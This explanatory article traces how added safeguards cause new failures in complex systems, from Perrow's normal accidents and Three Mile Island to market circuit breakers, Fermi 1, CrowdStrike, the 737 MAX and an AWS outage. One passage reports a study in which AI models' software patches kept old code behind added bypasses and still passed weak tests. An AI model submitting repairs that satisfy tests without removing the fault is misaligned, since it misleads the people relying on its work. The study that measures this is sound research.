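# Adding Technology to Fix the Failures of Complex Systems

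## What is the cycle of failure, fix and new failure?

When a technical system fails, the people who run it usually repair the fault and then add a layer to stop it from happening again. A layer is any component, program or procedure that people add to a system to prevent, detect or repair its failures, such as a backup, an alarm or a second computer that checks the first. The new layer prevents some failures, but it also makes the system more complex and has parts of its own that can fail. People also come to rely on the system more heavily once they trust it. This added complexity and dependence lead to a new failure, people respond by adding another layer, and the cycle repeats.

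A homeowner whose basement floods in heavy rain installs an electric pump. A storm cuts the power, the pump stops and the basement floods again, so the owner adds a battery. Two years later the battery is flat when it is needed, and the owner buys an alarm that monitors its charge. The alarm sends warnings over the home's wireless network, which sometimes drops out, so it needs another device to check that it is still connected. Each purchase makes sense, and the basement floods less often than it did at the start. But because floods are rarer, the owner has carpeted the basement and moved an office into it. A flood now costs far more, and finding out why the pump did not run means checking four devices instead of one.

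A complex system has many interacting parts, usually people and organisations as well as machines, and nobody can work out its behaviour by studying each part separately. Two properties make such systems hard to keep safe. Interactive complexity means that parts affect each other in ways the designers did not plan and the operators cannot see. Tight coupling means that trouble in one part reaches others before anyone can step in. According to PSNet's *Normal Accidents* (2019), a short summary on an American patient-safety website, many health care organisations are complex, but only hospitals are also tightly coupled, because their processes cannot wait once they have begun.

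A component is opaque if the people responsible for it cannot explain or predict its behaviour well enough to correct it. Dependence is the degree to which a service stops when someone switches a component off, because no workable substitute remains. The basement's owner depends little on the pump as long as a bucket would do. Dependence can grow without anyone choosing it, because people lose skills they no longer practise. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in her work on automation.

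### Three separate claims

Worries about the cycle tend to run together three claims that need different evidence:

1. People usually answer failures by adding technology.
2. Added layers bring new failures and make the whole harder to understand.
3. The process builds on itself until people lose control, meaning that they can no longer understand, correct or stop a system in time to prevent serious harm.

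The first two can be true while the third is false. People might always respond to failure with another device, and the devices might regularly cause new failures, yet the process could still end. Suppose that each fix leads, on average, to *r* new failures that need fixes of their own. One original failure then produces 1 + *r* + *r*² + … failures in all. If *r* is 0.5, the total is 2, and if *r* is 0.9, it is 10. The total grows without limit only when *r* reaches 1.

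The sum leaves out the size of the failures, though, and in the basement they became rarer but worse. It also leaves out how well people understand the system, and they could lose the ability to correct one that hardly ever fails.

The question comes up again with AI because AI can do every job in the cycle: finding faults, writing fixes, running systems and checking other AI. AI is also often opaque, so people may respond to a failure by adding a layer they cannot explain.

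### Forster, Ellul and Weinberg

The idea is older than computers. In *The Machine Stops*, Forster (1909) imagined people living in separate underground rooms, where a worldwide Machine supplies their food, music, beds and company. A woman named Vashti hears gasping noises in her music and complains to the Committee of the Mending Apparatus, which handles repairs. When she threatens to complain to the Central Committee, she learns that such complaints have to go through the same Mending Apparatus committee. Nothing improves, and people gradually stop objecting to the stinking bath water and mouldy artificial fruit. Then the beds fail all over the world, and the committee admits that the Mending Apparatus itself needs repair. The public responds with sympathy and agrees to wait.

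Forster's story is not evidence about real machinery, but it describes two problems, while most later writers concentrate on one. First, people lower their standards so far that they no longer recognize early defects as warnings. Then the repair layer itself breaks, and it has no backup.

The French sociologist Jacques Ellul used the idea of this cycle to describe modern society. By "technique" he meant efficient methods of every kind, from machines to administration. In *The Technological Society*, he argued that technique creates mainly technical problems, which only more technique can solve. In his example, households install disposal units that grind up food waste and wash it down the sink. The waste pollutes rivers, where bacteria need large amounts of oxygen to break it down, so engineers must find a way to put oxygen into the water. In a later book, *The Technological System*, he wrote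 that technology "nourishes itself with its own failures" and gave examples in which dependence on technology drives the cycle. Farmers who have used pesticides cannot simply stop, because the insects have adapted. High-yielding strains of wheat and rice need chemical fertiliser to grow.

Ellul went as far as the third claim. He compared technical progress to counting, in which one can always add another number, and thought that people had almost no power to halt it. His examples do not support so strong a claim. A city could ban the disposal units, and then nobody would need to oxygenate the river. Ellul answered that technicians are so bound by their roles that they act as mouthpieces for the process, and that refusing it would take a rare degree of collective independence. He supported this claim about how people behave mostly with examples that fit it, and did not count the cases in which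 people dropped a technology or lived with a problem.

Alvin Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, was optimistic about solving problems with technology. The historian Sean Johnston (2018), in *Alvin Weinberg and the Promotion of the Technological Fix*, dates Weinberg's phrase "technological fix" to 1965. A year later, in *Can Technology Replace Social Engineering?*, Weinberg (1966) described it as a technology that removes a social problem, or at least makes it easier to solve, without requiring people to change their attitudes. One of his examples is safer cars, which prevent injuries even if people keep driving drunk. Weinberg was writing about social problems rather than failing machines, but his reasoning helps explain why people turn to devices in both cases. Building a device takes far fewer decisions than persuading millions of individuals to behave differently,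 which is slow and uncertain.

Weinberg accepted the objection that fixes create new problems as they solve old ones. He called fixes "incomplete and metastable", and his main example follows the cycle. He thought the hydrogen bomb had made large-scale war less likely. Because the resulting peace was fragile, he proposed civil defence to steady it, and then nuclear-powered desalination plants to reduce the inequality between nations that threatened it in the long run. He claimed only that technology gives reformers more options and more time. Whether such fixes are worthwhile depends on whether anyone uses that time.

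### Perrow's theory of normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow turned these general worries into a theory of accidents. In *Normal Accidents*, an essay on the origins of his 1984 book of that name, he recalled that the book began with a request in 1979 for a position paper on the accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. He quickly decided that the complexity of an organisation's structure and the tight coupling of its processes had played a part, and that researchers had not yet explored this.

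Perrow writes in *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia entry on the theory, that every part of a system can fail, including its design, procedures and operators. People therefore build in safeguards, such as spare components, buffers and alarms. Occasionally two or more failures, perhaps small ones, interact in a way that nobody anticipated, defeating the safeguards and confusing the operators. If the system is also tightly coupled, the failure cascades from part to part and may bring down the whole system. Perrow calls this a system accident. It is "normal" because the possibility is inherent in the system, but he stresses that it is rare. Far more accidents come from the failure of a single component, and those are preventable.

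His two properties have fairly exact meanings. Interactions are complex where, for example, equipment sits close together, one component serves several others, feedback loops are common and operators have to infer the state of the plant from indirect readings. The opposite is "linear". Coupling is tight where steps cannot wait or change order, only one method works, and there is little slack and no substitute except those that the designers provided. The two vary independently, so systems fall into a grid. These are some of Perrow's placements:

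| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dams, rail transport | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, space missions |
| **Loose coupling** | Assembly lines, post offices | Universities, research firms |

Perrow thought nuclear plants were hard to organise because they combine tight coupling with complex interactions. A dam is tightly coupled, so when part of it gives way nobody can contain the failure, though everyone understands it. A university has complex interactions, so people often have no idea what a decision will lead to, but they can delay it, reverse it or replace the people involved. In a nuclear plant, tight coupling calls for quick decisions from the centre, where someone can see the whole plant, but complex interactions call for decisions by the operators on the spot, because only they can make sense of a strange combination of small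 faults.

Perrow concluded that more safeguards would not be enough for some systems with the potential for catastrophe, and that these need to be thoroughly redesigned, sharply reduced in scale or abandoned. In the updated edition of *Normal Accidents*, Perrow (1999) argued that the usual precautions add complexity and so may help create new kinds of accident. Other researchers dispute this and point to organisations that run hazardous systems safely through training and constant learning.

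### Three Mile Island

The accident began at about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, when the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped. The turbine and then the reactor shut down automatically, as they should have. Pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose, and a relief valve opened to let it out. The valve should have closed within seconds, but it stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours.

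A light in the control room led the operators to believe that the valve had closed, but the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that the light showed only that a signal to close the valve had been sent. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the American regulator, has a record of the relief valve sticking open at the same reactor on 29 March 1978, almost exactly a year before the accident. The plant had added the light as a fix after that kind of failure during start-up.

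Meanwhile the emergency cooling pumps had started automatically. The operators had learned to keep the cooling system from filling up completely, and the reading on their water gauge was rising, so they cut the flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. The gauge measured the level in a tank connected to the reactor. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, the vessel that held the core had no water-level instrument because it was always full in normal operation. The top of the core soon dried out and overheated.

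Alarms made things worse because more than 100 went off early in the accident, and the operators had no way to suppress the trivial ones. The firm that designed the plant had noticed this danger during design but left it unresolved. The panel was hard to read even before the accident. A shift supervisor testified to the President's Commission that there had never been fewer than 52 alarms lit.

Perrow counted four failures. Three had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device, apparently the light. Operators could easily have dealt with any one of these failures, but together they caused over half the core to melt.

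This accident is good evidence that an added layer can mislead people, but much weaker evidence that the plant had too many layers. One indicator misled the operators, but the plant also lacked an indicator that would have shown them the water level in the reactor. The President's Commission concluded that the emergency pumps would have prevented core damage, even with the valve open, if the operators had left them running. The containment building, the sealed shell around the reactor, kept most of the radioactive material in. People living nearby received an average extra dose of about 1 millirem, compared with about 6 from a chest X-ray, and the NRC reports no detectable effects on health.

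Not everyone attributes the Three Mile Island accident to complexity. In September 1977, the same type of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant, and operators there had made the same mistake with the emergency pumps. An engineer at the company that built both reactors warned in an internal memorandum that the same events at full power could damage the core. Neither the company nor the NRC passed the lesson on to the plants that needed it. On this account, a clear letter might have prevented the accident. Perrow himself wrote that people at the utility running Three Mile Island did not appear to have tried very hard to prevent accidents. He argued that even a plant whose staff did try would eventually have such an accident, but one accident at a carelessly run plant cannot show that.

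### What people added afterwards

The response to the Three Mile Island accident was largely to add safeguards. The NRC lists stricter equipment requirements, new devices to monitor radiation and limit accidents, regular emergency drills and at least two resident inspectors at every plant. It says these changes significantly improved safety, though it is judging its own reforms. Many of them involved training and supervision, so the response was only partly a matter of adding technology.

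Richard Cook, a physician who studied failures in medicine, doubted that this kind of response works as well as people hope. In his short treatise *How Complex Systems Fail*, he wrote that remedies after an accident usually make a system more complex and more tightly coupled. This leaves more room for latent defects, faults that do no harm until particular conditions trigger them, and makes a developing accident harder to spot and block. Cook also described a trade like the one in the basement example. New technology removes small, frequent failures but introduces the possibility of large, rare ones. Because the large failures are rare, a system may go through several other changes before one occurs, which makes it difficult to see what the technology contributed.

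Yet Cook also held that defences mostly work. He wrote that designed safety components stop most failures from going further, and that people on the spot catch most of the rest. This is consistent with his warnings, because a layer can block many accidents and still help cause a different one. The treatise gives no figures for either effect, so it doesn't show which is larger.

Some of the best evidence that the cycle need not keep escalating comes from Perrow, who observed that almost all the systems that began as both complex and tightly coupled had since become simpler or looser. The jet engine has less complex interactions than the piston engine it replaced. Air traffic controllers gained slack once they could assign aircraft to separate narrow routes. In the 1999 edition of his book, published less than three months before 2000, Perrow treated the expected failure of computers that could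 not handle the new date as the typical normal accident of its time. After the date had passed, he found that widespread repairs had apparently prevented a disaster, that the failures that did occur stayed isolated, and that the world was less tightly coupled than many people had thought. He still expected accidents at chemical and nuclear plants to increase, because their owners were neither trying hard enough to prevent them nor making the plants simpler.

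## Why do people fix failures by adding rather than removing?

Perrow found that some dangerous systems had become simpler, so people do not always respond to failures by adding technology. Whether they usually do is harder to establish. Psychologists have used puzzles to study the more general question of whether people try to improve things by adding parts even when removing one would work better.

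### Overlooked subtraction

Gabrielle Adams, Benjamin Converse, Andrew Hales and Leidy Klotz published the best-known experiments in the journal *Nature* in 2021. They first gave 1,585 people eight problems that could be solved by adding or removing something. According to Science News' *People add by default even when subtraction makes more sense*, most people added. In one problem, 94 participants had to make a pattern of squares on a grid symmetrical. Seventy-three added squares, 18 removed them and three kept the number the same.

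The researchers then offered 197 people on a university campus a dollar to steady the roof of a Lego structure so it would not fall on a figurine below. The roof rested on a single block at one corner of a wide pillar. Participants could add supports at 10 cents each, or remove the block and let the roof sit flat on the pillar. One group heard only the price of adding pieces, and 40 of its 98 members (41%) removed the block. The other group also heard that removing pieces was free, and 60 of 99 (61%) removed it.

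In an interview for UVA Today's *When It Comes to Problem-Solving*, Adams said that people in both groups knew removal was free when the researchers quizzed them, so the reminder probably worked by bringing the option to mind rather than by adding information. But 39 of the 99 people who heard it still left the block in place and gave up part of their dollar, so forgetting about removal may not be the whole explanation.

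Participants removed less when the researchers distracted them with a second task, and more after three practice rounds. An engineer restoring a failed service at night is probably more like the distracted participants. The researchers also counted eight additions for every removal in suggestions that staff and others had sent to an organisation's new leader. The only good exceptions they found to this preference for adding involved something plainly out of place, such as liver in a grilled cheese sandwich, and old safeguards rarely look that out of place.

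In *More Instructions Make Fewer Subtractions*, Fischer, Winter and colleagues (2021) argued that the experiments had nudged people towards adding. The instructions always put "add" before "subtract", and even the group without the reminder was told the price of adding. The figurine may also have drawn attention to the front of the tower, away from the removable block at the back.

In *People overlook subtractive changes differently depending on age, culture, and task*, Juvrud, Myers and Nyström (2024) tested part of this objection by varying the order of the two options and the position of the Lego structure. Neither made a difference, but their participants did not clearly favour adding in the first place. In the Lego task, a bias towards adding appeared only when the researchers counted solutions that both added and removed bricks as additive. Swedish adults removed bricks more often than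 Americans, though only 25 Swedes and 30 Americans took part in that task. In the team's computer game, players tended to repeat whichever method had opened earlier doors, which suggests that a preference for adding is partly a habit.

Larger studies have mostly found the bias, but not in every task. FORRT's database of repeated experiments, in its entry *People systematically overlook subtractive changes*, lists a successful 2022 replication by Fillon and colleagues, whose participants produced 1,155 additive ideas and 297 subtractive ones. In *Individual Differences in Subtractive Thinking and Creative Problem-Solving*, Martinez, Koff and George (2024) gave three tasks to 252 people. Only a fifth proposed removing something in the Lego task, but in the grid task, where removing was quicker, participants removed squares about three quarters of the time. The researchers suspect that participants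 paid closer attention because a supervisor was watching them by video. People who removed parts in one task were hardly more likely to do so in another, so the tendency to subtract does not look like a fixed trait.

*Influence of solution efficiency and valence of instruction* (Uhler, Jordan and colleagues, 2026) gives the best estimate of the bias's size, using hypotheses and methods registered in advance. People added in 57% of cases in the first study and 54% in the second. In the second study's symmetry puzzle, the share fell from 69% when adding and removing took equal effort to 40% when removing took less. So the preference is modest, and people can overcome it when they can see that removing is easier. None of these experiments involved a safety system or recorded what engineers do after real failures, where the effect of removing something is often much harder to see.

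### Structural deepening

An engineer who considers every option may still have good reason to add. In *Technologies and Improvement*, a set of workshop slides, the economist W. Brian Arthur (2008) observes that people push a technology to perform better until some part of it reaches a physical limit. They can then replace the part with a better one or add a system that works around the limit. Arthur calls adding such a system structural deepening. Each added system has limits of its own, so people add further systems to deal with those.

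His main example is the compressor of a jet engine, which squeezes air before the fuel burns:

1. Engineers moved from two or three compressors to a larger assembly of them.
2. The assembly had to work in varying conditions, so they added guide vanes to regulate the incoming air.
3. The vanes needed a control system to sense those conditions and adjust them.
4. Compressed air could surge backwards through the engine, so engineers added valves to prevent this.
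5. The valves needed their own sensing and control system.

Frank Whittle's 1936 jet engine prototype had a few hundred parts. By 2008, a comparable engine had more than 22,000 and was 40 to 50 times as powerful.

Those figures show how much complexity can grow without anyone making a foolish decision, but they do not show that the engine became less safe or harder to control. Counting parts reveals little about how they interact, and the extra parts made the engine much more powerful. Safety and reliability are also only one of the four reasons Arthur gives for adding systems, alongside better performance, a wider range of tasks and the ability to cope with changing conditions. Structural deepening therefore explains growth in complexity in general, including growth from fixing failures.

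Arthur thinks a technology gathers additions until further ones bring little benefit, and then a technology based on a new principle replaces it. The jet engine, which Perrow counted as a simplification, was one such replacement, but it then gathered thousands of parts of its own. The archaeologist Joseph Tainter has argued that whole societies also get diminishing returns from added complexity.

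### Lehman's law

Software also tends to grow more complex. In 1968, the computer scientist Manny Lehman began studying how IBM developed its programs, and he later examined the growth of OS/360, a large operating system. From this work he drew several "laws" of software evolution. The second, as he states it in *Laws of Software Evolution Revisited*, is that a program grows more complex as people change it, unless they also work to maintain or reduce its complexity. The law covers programs that do a job in the real world. Developers must keep adapting these programs as their surroundings change, and each change connects parts in new ways that nobody planned as a whole.

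In Lehman's explanation, developers who spend time simplifying a program have less time to add what users want, but if they don't simplify it, every later change becomes harder. With limited staff, the program's growth slows either way. Developers notice the delay from simplifying this month, whereas the harm from neglect builds gradually and may fall on other developers.

Critics objected from the start that Lehman was describing how people behaved, perhaps only at IBM in the 1970s, and that such behaviour could change. He had studied about five systems, the best of which supplied about twenty data points, and he admitted that he chose the word "law" partly on strong intuition. According to *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project* (2020), several later studies have found that the law of increasing complexity and two of Lehman's other laws hold for most open-source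 projects, though not all.

The law is difficult to test because researchers do not agree on what complexity is, as Mens (2016) points out in *Research trends in structural software complexity*. The word "unless" makes testing even harder, because when a program becomes simpler, a defender of the law can reply that somebody must have done the necessary work. The law is more useful as a warning to managers that simplicity needs its own time and money, which few failures prompt anyone to provide.

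### Credit, blame and deferred costs

People have further reasons to add when others are judging them. Hal Arkes, a decision-making researcher who was not involved in the Virginia experiments, told Science News that leaders who add staff and money make friends, whereas cutting has "serious downsides". Adams suggested to UVA Today that people can more easily show what they contributed when they have added something, and may get more praise for it. She said the experiments did not establish where the bias comes from.

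The incentives are probably stronger after an accident, when the public wants to see a response and a manager can point to a new alarm. Suppose that an old alarm prevents one accident every 50 years, but distracts operators badly enough to cause one every 25 years. Removing it would make the plant safer, but nobody would see the accidents this prevented. Eventually an accident will happen that the alarm would have caught, and investigators will find the name of the manager who removed it. If the manager leaves the alarm in place and it distracts an operator into causing an accident, investigators will probably blame the operator.

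The people who add a safeguard often do not have to deal with the complexity it adds. At Three Mile Island, the operators, not the designers, had to cope with the alarms. A safety department can likewise require another check without having to find the staff time for it.

Some caution about removal is reasonable, however. Removing a part safely requires knowing everything that relies on it, while adding one may require understanding only the failure being fixed. People who understand a system poorly therefore have a good reason to prefer adding, but their additions may make the system harder for the next person to understand.

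AI models that repair software also tend to add, even though they have no career incentives. In *To Add Is Machine, To Delete Is Human*, Ebrahimi, Hasan and colleagues (2026) compared software patches by five leading models with those that human developers had written for the same problems. In 29% of the AI patches that passed the tests, the model kept code that the developers had removed, adding a condition or bypass around it. In the most common version, the patch handled the reported fault and left the old code to handle every other case.

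The tests allowed this because they rarely checked whether the old code was gone. Ebrahimi and colleagues took 34 problems in which the human repair deleted a lot of code, and added a check that failed if a particular piece of old code remained. With this check, the success rate of four newer models fell from 63% to 42%. Keeping the old code is not always a mistake, because some problems have more than one valid repair. But when a test checks only whether the fault is gone, a repair that removes the cause scores no higher than one that leaves it in place. A small model left less unwanted code behind after the researchers added examples of deletion to its training, so the choice of training examples also matters.

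### Trading halts from 1987 to 2020

American stock markets have gone through this cycle several times. On 19 October 1987, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies' shares, fell 22.6%. A safeguard called "portfolio insurance" contributed to the fall. Many large investors used it to limit their losses by selling stock-index futures (contracts tied to the future level of the market) as prices fell. When many of them sold at once, they pushed prices down further, so the strategy required more selling.

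A presidential task force recommended trading halts, and in October 1988 the exchanges introduced the first circuit breaker, a rule that stops trading when prices fall by a set amount. It closed the market for an hour if the Dow dropped 250 points in a day, and for two hours if the drop reached 400. The pause was meant to give investors time to assess the news and find buyers.

The rule had a latent defect, because its limits were set in points and became a smaller share of the index as prices rose. In 1988, 250 points was about 12% of the index. The exchanges later raised the limits to 350 and 550 points, but 350 points was less than 5% of the index when the breaker first stopped trading, on 27 October 1997. Trading resumed after half an hour, prices soon hit the second limit, and the market closed early. The exchanges then switched to percentages and set the first limit at 10%.

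That limit was too high to trigger the market-wide breaker during the flash crash of 6 May 2010. The Dow fell almost 1,000 points, or about 9%, and recovered most of the loss within minutes. Some shares briefly traded for a penny and others for $100,000. An automatic rule at the Chicago futures exchange does seem to have helped. It stopped trading in one heavily sold contract for five seconds, and the contract's price then began to recover.

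Regulators responded within weeks by approving pauses for individual shares whose prices moved 10% in five minutes. A single mistaken trade could set off such a pause, so in 2013 the exchanges began replacing the pauses with price bands, known as "limit up-limit down". The bands prevent trades too far from a share's average price over the previous five minutes. For the largest companies, the limit is 5% either way during most of the day. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes. The exchanges also lowered the first market-wide limit to 7% and now measure it on the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large companies.

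On 24 August 2015 the bands caused more than a thousand halts. Most of them affected exchange-traded funds, which hold baskets of shares but trade like a single share. Traders normally keep a fund's price close to the value of its holdings by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other. That morning many shares had opened late or stopped trading, so traders could not tell what the funds were worth, and halts in the funds also hindered their trading. Some funds sold for far less than their holdings were worth. The designers had written a rule for each security separately, but their prices depended on one another, which is the kind of hidden interaction Perrow described. The exchanges kept the bands, but changed how the rules set a starting price when a share had not yet traded that day and coordinated how trading restarts after a halt.

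Chinese regulators instead removed a safeguard that had failed. On 1 January 2016 they brought in a circuit breaker that stopped trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall in the main index and closed the market for the day after 7%. The two limits were so close that investors had a reason to sell during or just after the first halt, before the second one stopped them from selling. The market closed early on 4 January, and again on 7 January, less than half an hour after opening. The regulators suspended the rule that night. Removing the breaker was unusually easy because it was only a few days old, so nobody had come to depend on it, and it looked so harmful that keeping it would have brought more blame than dropping it.

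In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, the American market-wide circuit breaker halted trading for the first time since 1997. It did so on four days, for 15 minutes each time, and prices did not reach the second limit, a 13% fall, on any of them. Many in the industry judged the halts useful because trading resumed in an orderly way. They may well be right, but nobody can rerun the month without the halts to check. A regulator who wanted to remove the breaker would now have to argue against a safeguard that appeared to work.

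## How can a safeguard cause an accident?

The trading halts of 2015 and 2016 unsettled markets that regulators had wanted them to calm. Safeguards in machines and software can also make things worse, in at least five ways. A safeguard can break, act on false information, clash with another automatic mechanism, spread a failure, or encourage people to take more risk. Each of these calls for a different precaution. For example, stronger fastenings might have prevented the first accident described here, but they would not help when equipment does exactly what its designers specified.

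### The safeguard breaks

Fermi 1 was a nuclear power reactor near Detroit, cooled by liquid sodium. Flanagan (2019), in *Overview of Past U.S. SFR Operations Experience*, traces its accident to a safety review in 1956. The reviewers worried that fuel from a melted core might collect at the bottom of the reactor and restart the chain reaction, so in 1959 the designers added six zirconium plates beneath the core to split up any molten fuel that fell on them. The plates were about a millimetre thick, and three screws held each one in place.

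The first signs of trouble came in June 1966, when the sodium leaving one part of the core was 20 to 25% hotter than elsewhere, according to Lochbaum (2016) in *Nuclear Plant Accidents*, a blog post for the Union of Concerned Scientists. By August the gap had grown to more than 40%. Workers suspected either the fuel or faulty thermometers, so they moved the hot fuel assemblies (bundles of fuel rods) to other positions. The hot spots moved at each start-up, but Flanagan notes that they did not follow the assemblies. A loose plate drifting in the coolant would produce that pattern.

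On 5 October 1966 the operators had raised the reactor to about 15% of full power when radiation alarms sounded, and they shut it down. Two plates had come loose, and the coolant had carried at least one up against the underside of the core. Bucknor, Brunett and Grabaskas (2016), in *Toward a Mechanistic Source Term in Advanced Reactors*, put the coolant flow into two of the 105 assemblies at about 3% of normal. Fuel melted in both, and two more assemblies were damaged.

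Finding the cause took far longer than the accident. *Compilation of Current Technical Experience at Enrico Fermi Atomic Power Plant*, a series of monthly reports, records that workers discovered an object under the core in September 1967 but did not identify it as one of the plates until late January 1968 (Costello, 1968). They found the second loose plate in November 1968. Costello (1969) judged it the more likely cause because it was flatter than the first.

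By then the engineers had already decided to take out the remaining plates, partly because a screw was missing from one of them. Costello's report for April 1968 shows that they had considered fastening the plates more firmly and had tested a device to nail them down with an explosive charge. They set that idea aside because their work on removal was going well. The plant never replaced the plates. Lochbaum (2013) writes in *Meltdown Proof* that the plant later judged the accident the plates were meant for, a complete loss of coolant flow, to be impossible.

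People removed a safeguard that had failed, but they also added others. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Report on Enrico Fermi 1* (1969) lists guards to keep the coolant inlets clear, a new neutron monitor and a device for detecting malfunctions. The reactor restarted in 1970.

Fermi 1 is unusually clear evidence that a safeguard can cause the accident it is meant to contain, since without the plates nothing would have blocked the flow. It is not evidence against safeguards in general, because the thermometers gave months of warning, the building's ventilation closed automatically, and NRC's *Fermi* reports no abnormal release of radiation.

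Security software can break too, and on millions of machines at once. The American company CrowdStrike sells a program called Falcon that detects attacks on computers. Part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where it can see and block almost everything. This part also loads early when a computer starts, so it is ready before any malicious program. Attackers change their methods quickly, so CrowdStrike frequently sends Falcon files of new patterns to look for, without changing the program itself.

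CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) describes how one of these files caused a worldwide outage. In February 2024 the company added a way of detecting attacks that misuse the channels through which programs exchange data. Its definition listed 21 items of information to check, but the code on customers' machines supplied only 20. Nobody noticed, because every test and every early file accepted any value for the 21st item, so the program never tried to read it.

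On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike released a file that did require a particular value there. A checking program approved the file because it was also written on the assumption that there would be 21 items. On customers' machines, Falcon tried to read an item that did not exist. When this error occurs in an ordinary program, usually only that program stops, but an error in the kernel crashes the whole computer. Many machines loaded Falcon and the same file when they restarted, and crashed again.

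More than 8 million Windows computers entered this loop, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*. CrowdStrike withdrew the file in under 90 minutes, but computers that could not finish starting often could not receive the correction. Technicians had to start many of them in a special mode and delete the file by hand. It took until 29 July for about 99% of the affected program's installations to come back online.

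The features that made Falcon a strong safeguard also made its failure severe. It loaded early to get ahead of attackers, ran in the kernel to stop them, and received rapid updates to keep up with them. Yet this update was not an emergency. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) says it was meant to gather data on possible new attack techniques. The company could have sent it to a small group of machines first. It has since introduced staged releases and let customers choose when to accept such files, but most of its other remedies were further checks.

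### The safeguard acts on false information

Boeing added the software involved in the 737 MAX crashes to correct a handling problem. The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and were mounted higher and further forward. When the nose was already high, the engine casings produced extra lift, which made it too easy for pilots to pull the nose higher still. Certification rules require the controls to grow heavier as a plane approaches a stall, the point at which its wings lose lift. The software, called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), tilted the horizontal part of the tail to push the nose down.

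The first version of MCAS activated only when the angle between the wing and the oncoming air was steep and the g-force was strong. It could move the tail by only 0.6 degrees. In 2016, Boeing extended the system to slower flight, where g-forces are low, so it dropped the g-force condition. It also raised the limit to 2.5 degrees each time MCAS operated. The plane had two sensors for the angle of the wing, but MCAS used only one on any flight.

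On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 left Jakarta with a replacement sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS began to push the nose down. The captain brought it back up with switches on his control column, which stopped MCAS for five seconds before it started again. He did this more than 20 times. Then he handed control to the first officer, who made shorter corrections, and the plane dived into the sea. All 189 people on board died.

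Another crew had dealt with the same fault in the same plane the night before. They switched off the motor that moves the tail, adjusted the tail by hand and landed safely, but in their written report they did not mention switching off the motor.

After the crash, Boeing reminded pilots of this procedure. The crew of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 tried it on 10 March 2019, when a sensor failed just after take-off. But by then the plane was flying too fast for them to turn the hand wheel that moves the tail. They switched the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. All 157 people on board died, bringing the death toll from the two crashes to 346.

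MCAS gave the controls the required feel in a situation that airline pilots rarely enter. In exchange, the repair took away some of the pilots' control:

- On earlier 737s, pulling back on the column stopped automatic systems from pushing the nose down with the tail. MCAS had to work while pilots were pulling back, so Boeing bypassed this protection.
- Earlier 737s also had separate switches for turning off the automatic and the pilots' own electric control of the tail. On the MAX, turning off one meant turning off both.
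- Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, so the Lion Air crew did not know that it existed.

Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond to a mistaken activation within about three seconds. A US congressional inquiry found that one of Boeing's test pilots had needed more than ten seconds in a simulator in 2012, and had called the outcome catastrophic.

The false readings were one of several causes. Indonesian investigators also criticised the airline's maintenance, and American investigators said that the Ethiopian report paid too little attention to the crew's performance. But on both flights the other sensor gave a very different reading, so simply comparing the two would have exposed the fault. Boeing's revised MCAS makes that comparison and does not operate if the sensors differ by 5.5 degrees or more. The original plane was supposed to warn pilots when the sensors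 disagreed, but because of a software error the warning worked only on planes with an optional display.

False information from a safeguard can also mislead the people who decide whether to act on it. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) cites the political scientist Scott Sagan, who found that false indications from safety devices and backups in the American missile-warning system had nearly triggered nuclear war. People could question those warnings before anyone launched a missile, whereas MCAS moved the tail directly, and the pilots had to work out why while trying to counter it.

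### Two automatic mechanisms interfere

Engineers often duplicate a component so that one copy can take over if another fails. They then need something to manage the copies, and Downer points out that this manager has to be at least as reliable as the most critical function it supports. Engineers cannot simply duplicate the manager, because the duplicates would need managing too.

Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing services to other organisations, had an accident of this kind in October 2025. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* concerns a large database service in Virginia that many other AWS services depend on. Other computers find the database through DNS, the internet's address book. AWS uses automation to keep the service's hundreds of thousands of DNS records up to date. A program called the Planner regularly draws up a new list of addresses, and three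 copies of a program called the Enactor put the lists into effect. The copies run independently in separate locations so that a failure in one place does not stop the updates.

Late on 19 October, two Enactors interfered with each other:

1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the plan in force. It then met unusually long delays while applying it.
2. Meanwhile, the Planner produced many newer plans, and another Enactor quickly applied the latest.
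3. This second Enactor began a routine clean-up to delete plans much older than its own.
4. The delayed Enactor finally reached the database's main address and replaced the new plan with its old one. It had checked the plan's age only at the start, and that result was now out of date.
5. The clean-up deleted the old plan, which was now the live one, and so removed every address from the record.

Every step had a sensible purpose. The copies protected against local failures, the check prevented old plans from replacing new ones, and the clean-up removed clutter. But together they left an empty record, which the automation could not repair because it could no longer apply any plan. Engineers traced the problem to DNS in 50 minutes and restored the records by hand less than two hours later.

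The disruption continued for another 12 hours because other automatic systems had trouble recovering. The system that manages AWS's physical servers had lost contact with many of them while the database was unreachable. Once the database was back, the system tried to reconnect to so many servers at once that its attempts expired and it had to start them again. Engineers had no established procedure for this, so they limited incoming requests and restarted selected machines.

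Then a safeguard began to remove healthy equipment. AWS's load balancers spread traffic across many servers, and a separate system checks the servers and takes out any that fail. That morning, AWS was bringing new servers into service before their network settings had fully arrived, so the servers failed the checks, passed them a little later and then failed again. The extra work slowed the checking system, which triggered automatic switches away from whole locations and took more capacity out of use. Engineers solved the problem at 9:36 a.m. by turning off the automatic switching.

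Even the customer help system had a version of this problem. It moved to another region as planned, and its designers had set it to bypass an account-checking service if that service didn't respond. But the service responded with invalid answers, which locked customers out.

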